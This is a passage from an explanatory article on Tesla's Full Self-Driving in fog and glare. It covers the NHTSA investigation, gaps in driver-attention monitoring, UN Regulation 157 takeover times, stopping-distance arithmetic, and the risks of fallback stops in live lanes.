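Musk has defended dropping radar. In a post that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar made the overall signal noisier, and that humans also drive with eyes. In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminated the degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for test results on this method and for the communications, reports and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", a document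 Tesla had already submitted.

Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better handling of speed in bad weather in its November 2026 release notes, which Teslarati published in *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The notes give no miss rate or warning time. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to mid-October 2026. It still shows the engineering analysis as the latest stage of the investigation and lists no recall over visibility.

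Digital Trends also describes a weakness in how Tesla monitors drivers' attention. According to the owner's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore blind the road cameras and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses that disable the attention check. In its November release notes, Tesla says monitoring has improved for drivers wearing hats or sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

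### Handing over, slowing down and stopping

UN Regulation No. 157 generally allows drivers of conditionally automated cars ten seconds to respond to a transition demand (a request to take over). That is longer than the six or seven seconds that produced the best reactions in some experiments, but shorter than the 16 to 30 seconds that drivers needed for the best awareness of their surroundings.

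The car has to keep driving during those ten seconds. At 110 km/h, it covers 306 metres in that time. If it then starts its emergency stop routine and brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally intends for this routine, it needs another 117 metres to stop. That is no problem if the demand comes well before a motorway exit, but in fog with 100 metres of visibility, the car would travel three times as far as its cameras can see before the routine began. The regulation's exception for severe failure or imminent danger helps only if the system recognises the situation.

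Slowing down before or during the request gives the driver more time. At 60 km/h, the car takes six seconds to cover 100 metres of visible road, instead of 3.3. If the alert comes one second after a stationary van appears, a driver with the average reaction time from the simulator study can brake at 6 m/s² and stop with about eight metres to spare. Slowing may surprise drivers behind, but much less than stopping would.

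Stopping in a live lane creates a new hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases that the news site Electrek matched to Tesla's reports. In October 2025, one Tesla was stationary in the centre lane of a Florida freeway and another on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when other vehicles hit them. Both drivers died. The reports list driver assistance as engaged and the speed as zero, but Tesla redacted the crash narratives and software versions.

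Nobody outside the company and the agency can therefore tell why the cars stopped. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* mentions one possibility, that the cars braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Another is that the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill and the system stopped the cars because the drivers didn't respond. In that case, the fallback would have worked as designed and still put the cars in the path of traffic.

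The danger of stopping in a lane depends on how long the car stays there and who comes up behind. If it stops for five minutes in a lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 83 will approach it. If one driver in 10,000 fails to avoid a stationary car, the chance of a collision is about 0.8%. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the 100 dangerous failures that occur in a million hours, but causes one unnecessary stop of this kind every 100 hours. Those 10,000 stops would add about 83 collisions, cancelling most of the monitor's benefit.

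Pulling over onto the shoulder avoids most of this exposure, but the car has to find the shoulder and check that it is empty, perhaps with the same cameras that the fog has degraded. A separate sensor, or a path stored while the view was still clear, would make the manoeuvre more credible. Automatic fallback removes only the driver's reaction time. The monitor still has to recognise the fog, and if that takes five seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels 153 metres into it before any fallback can begin.
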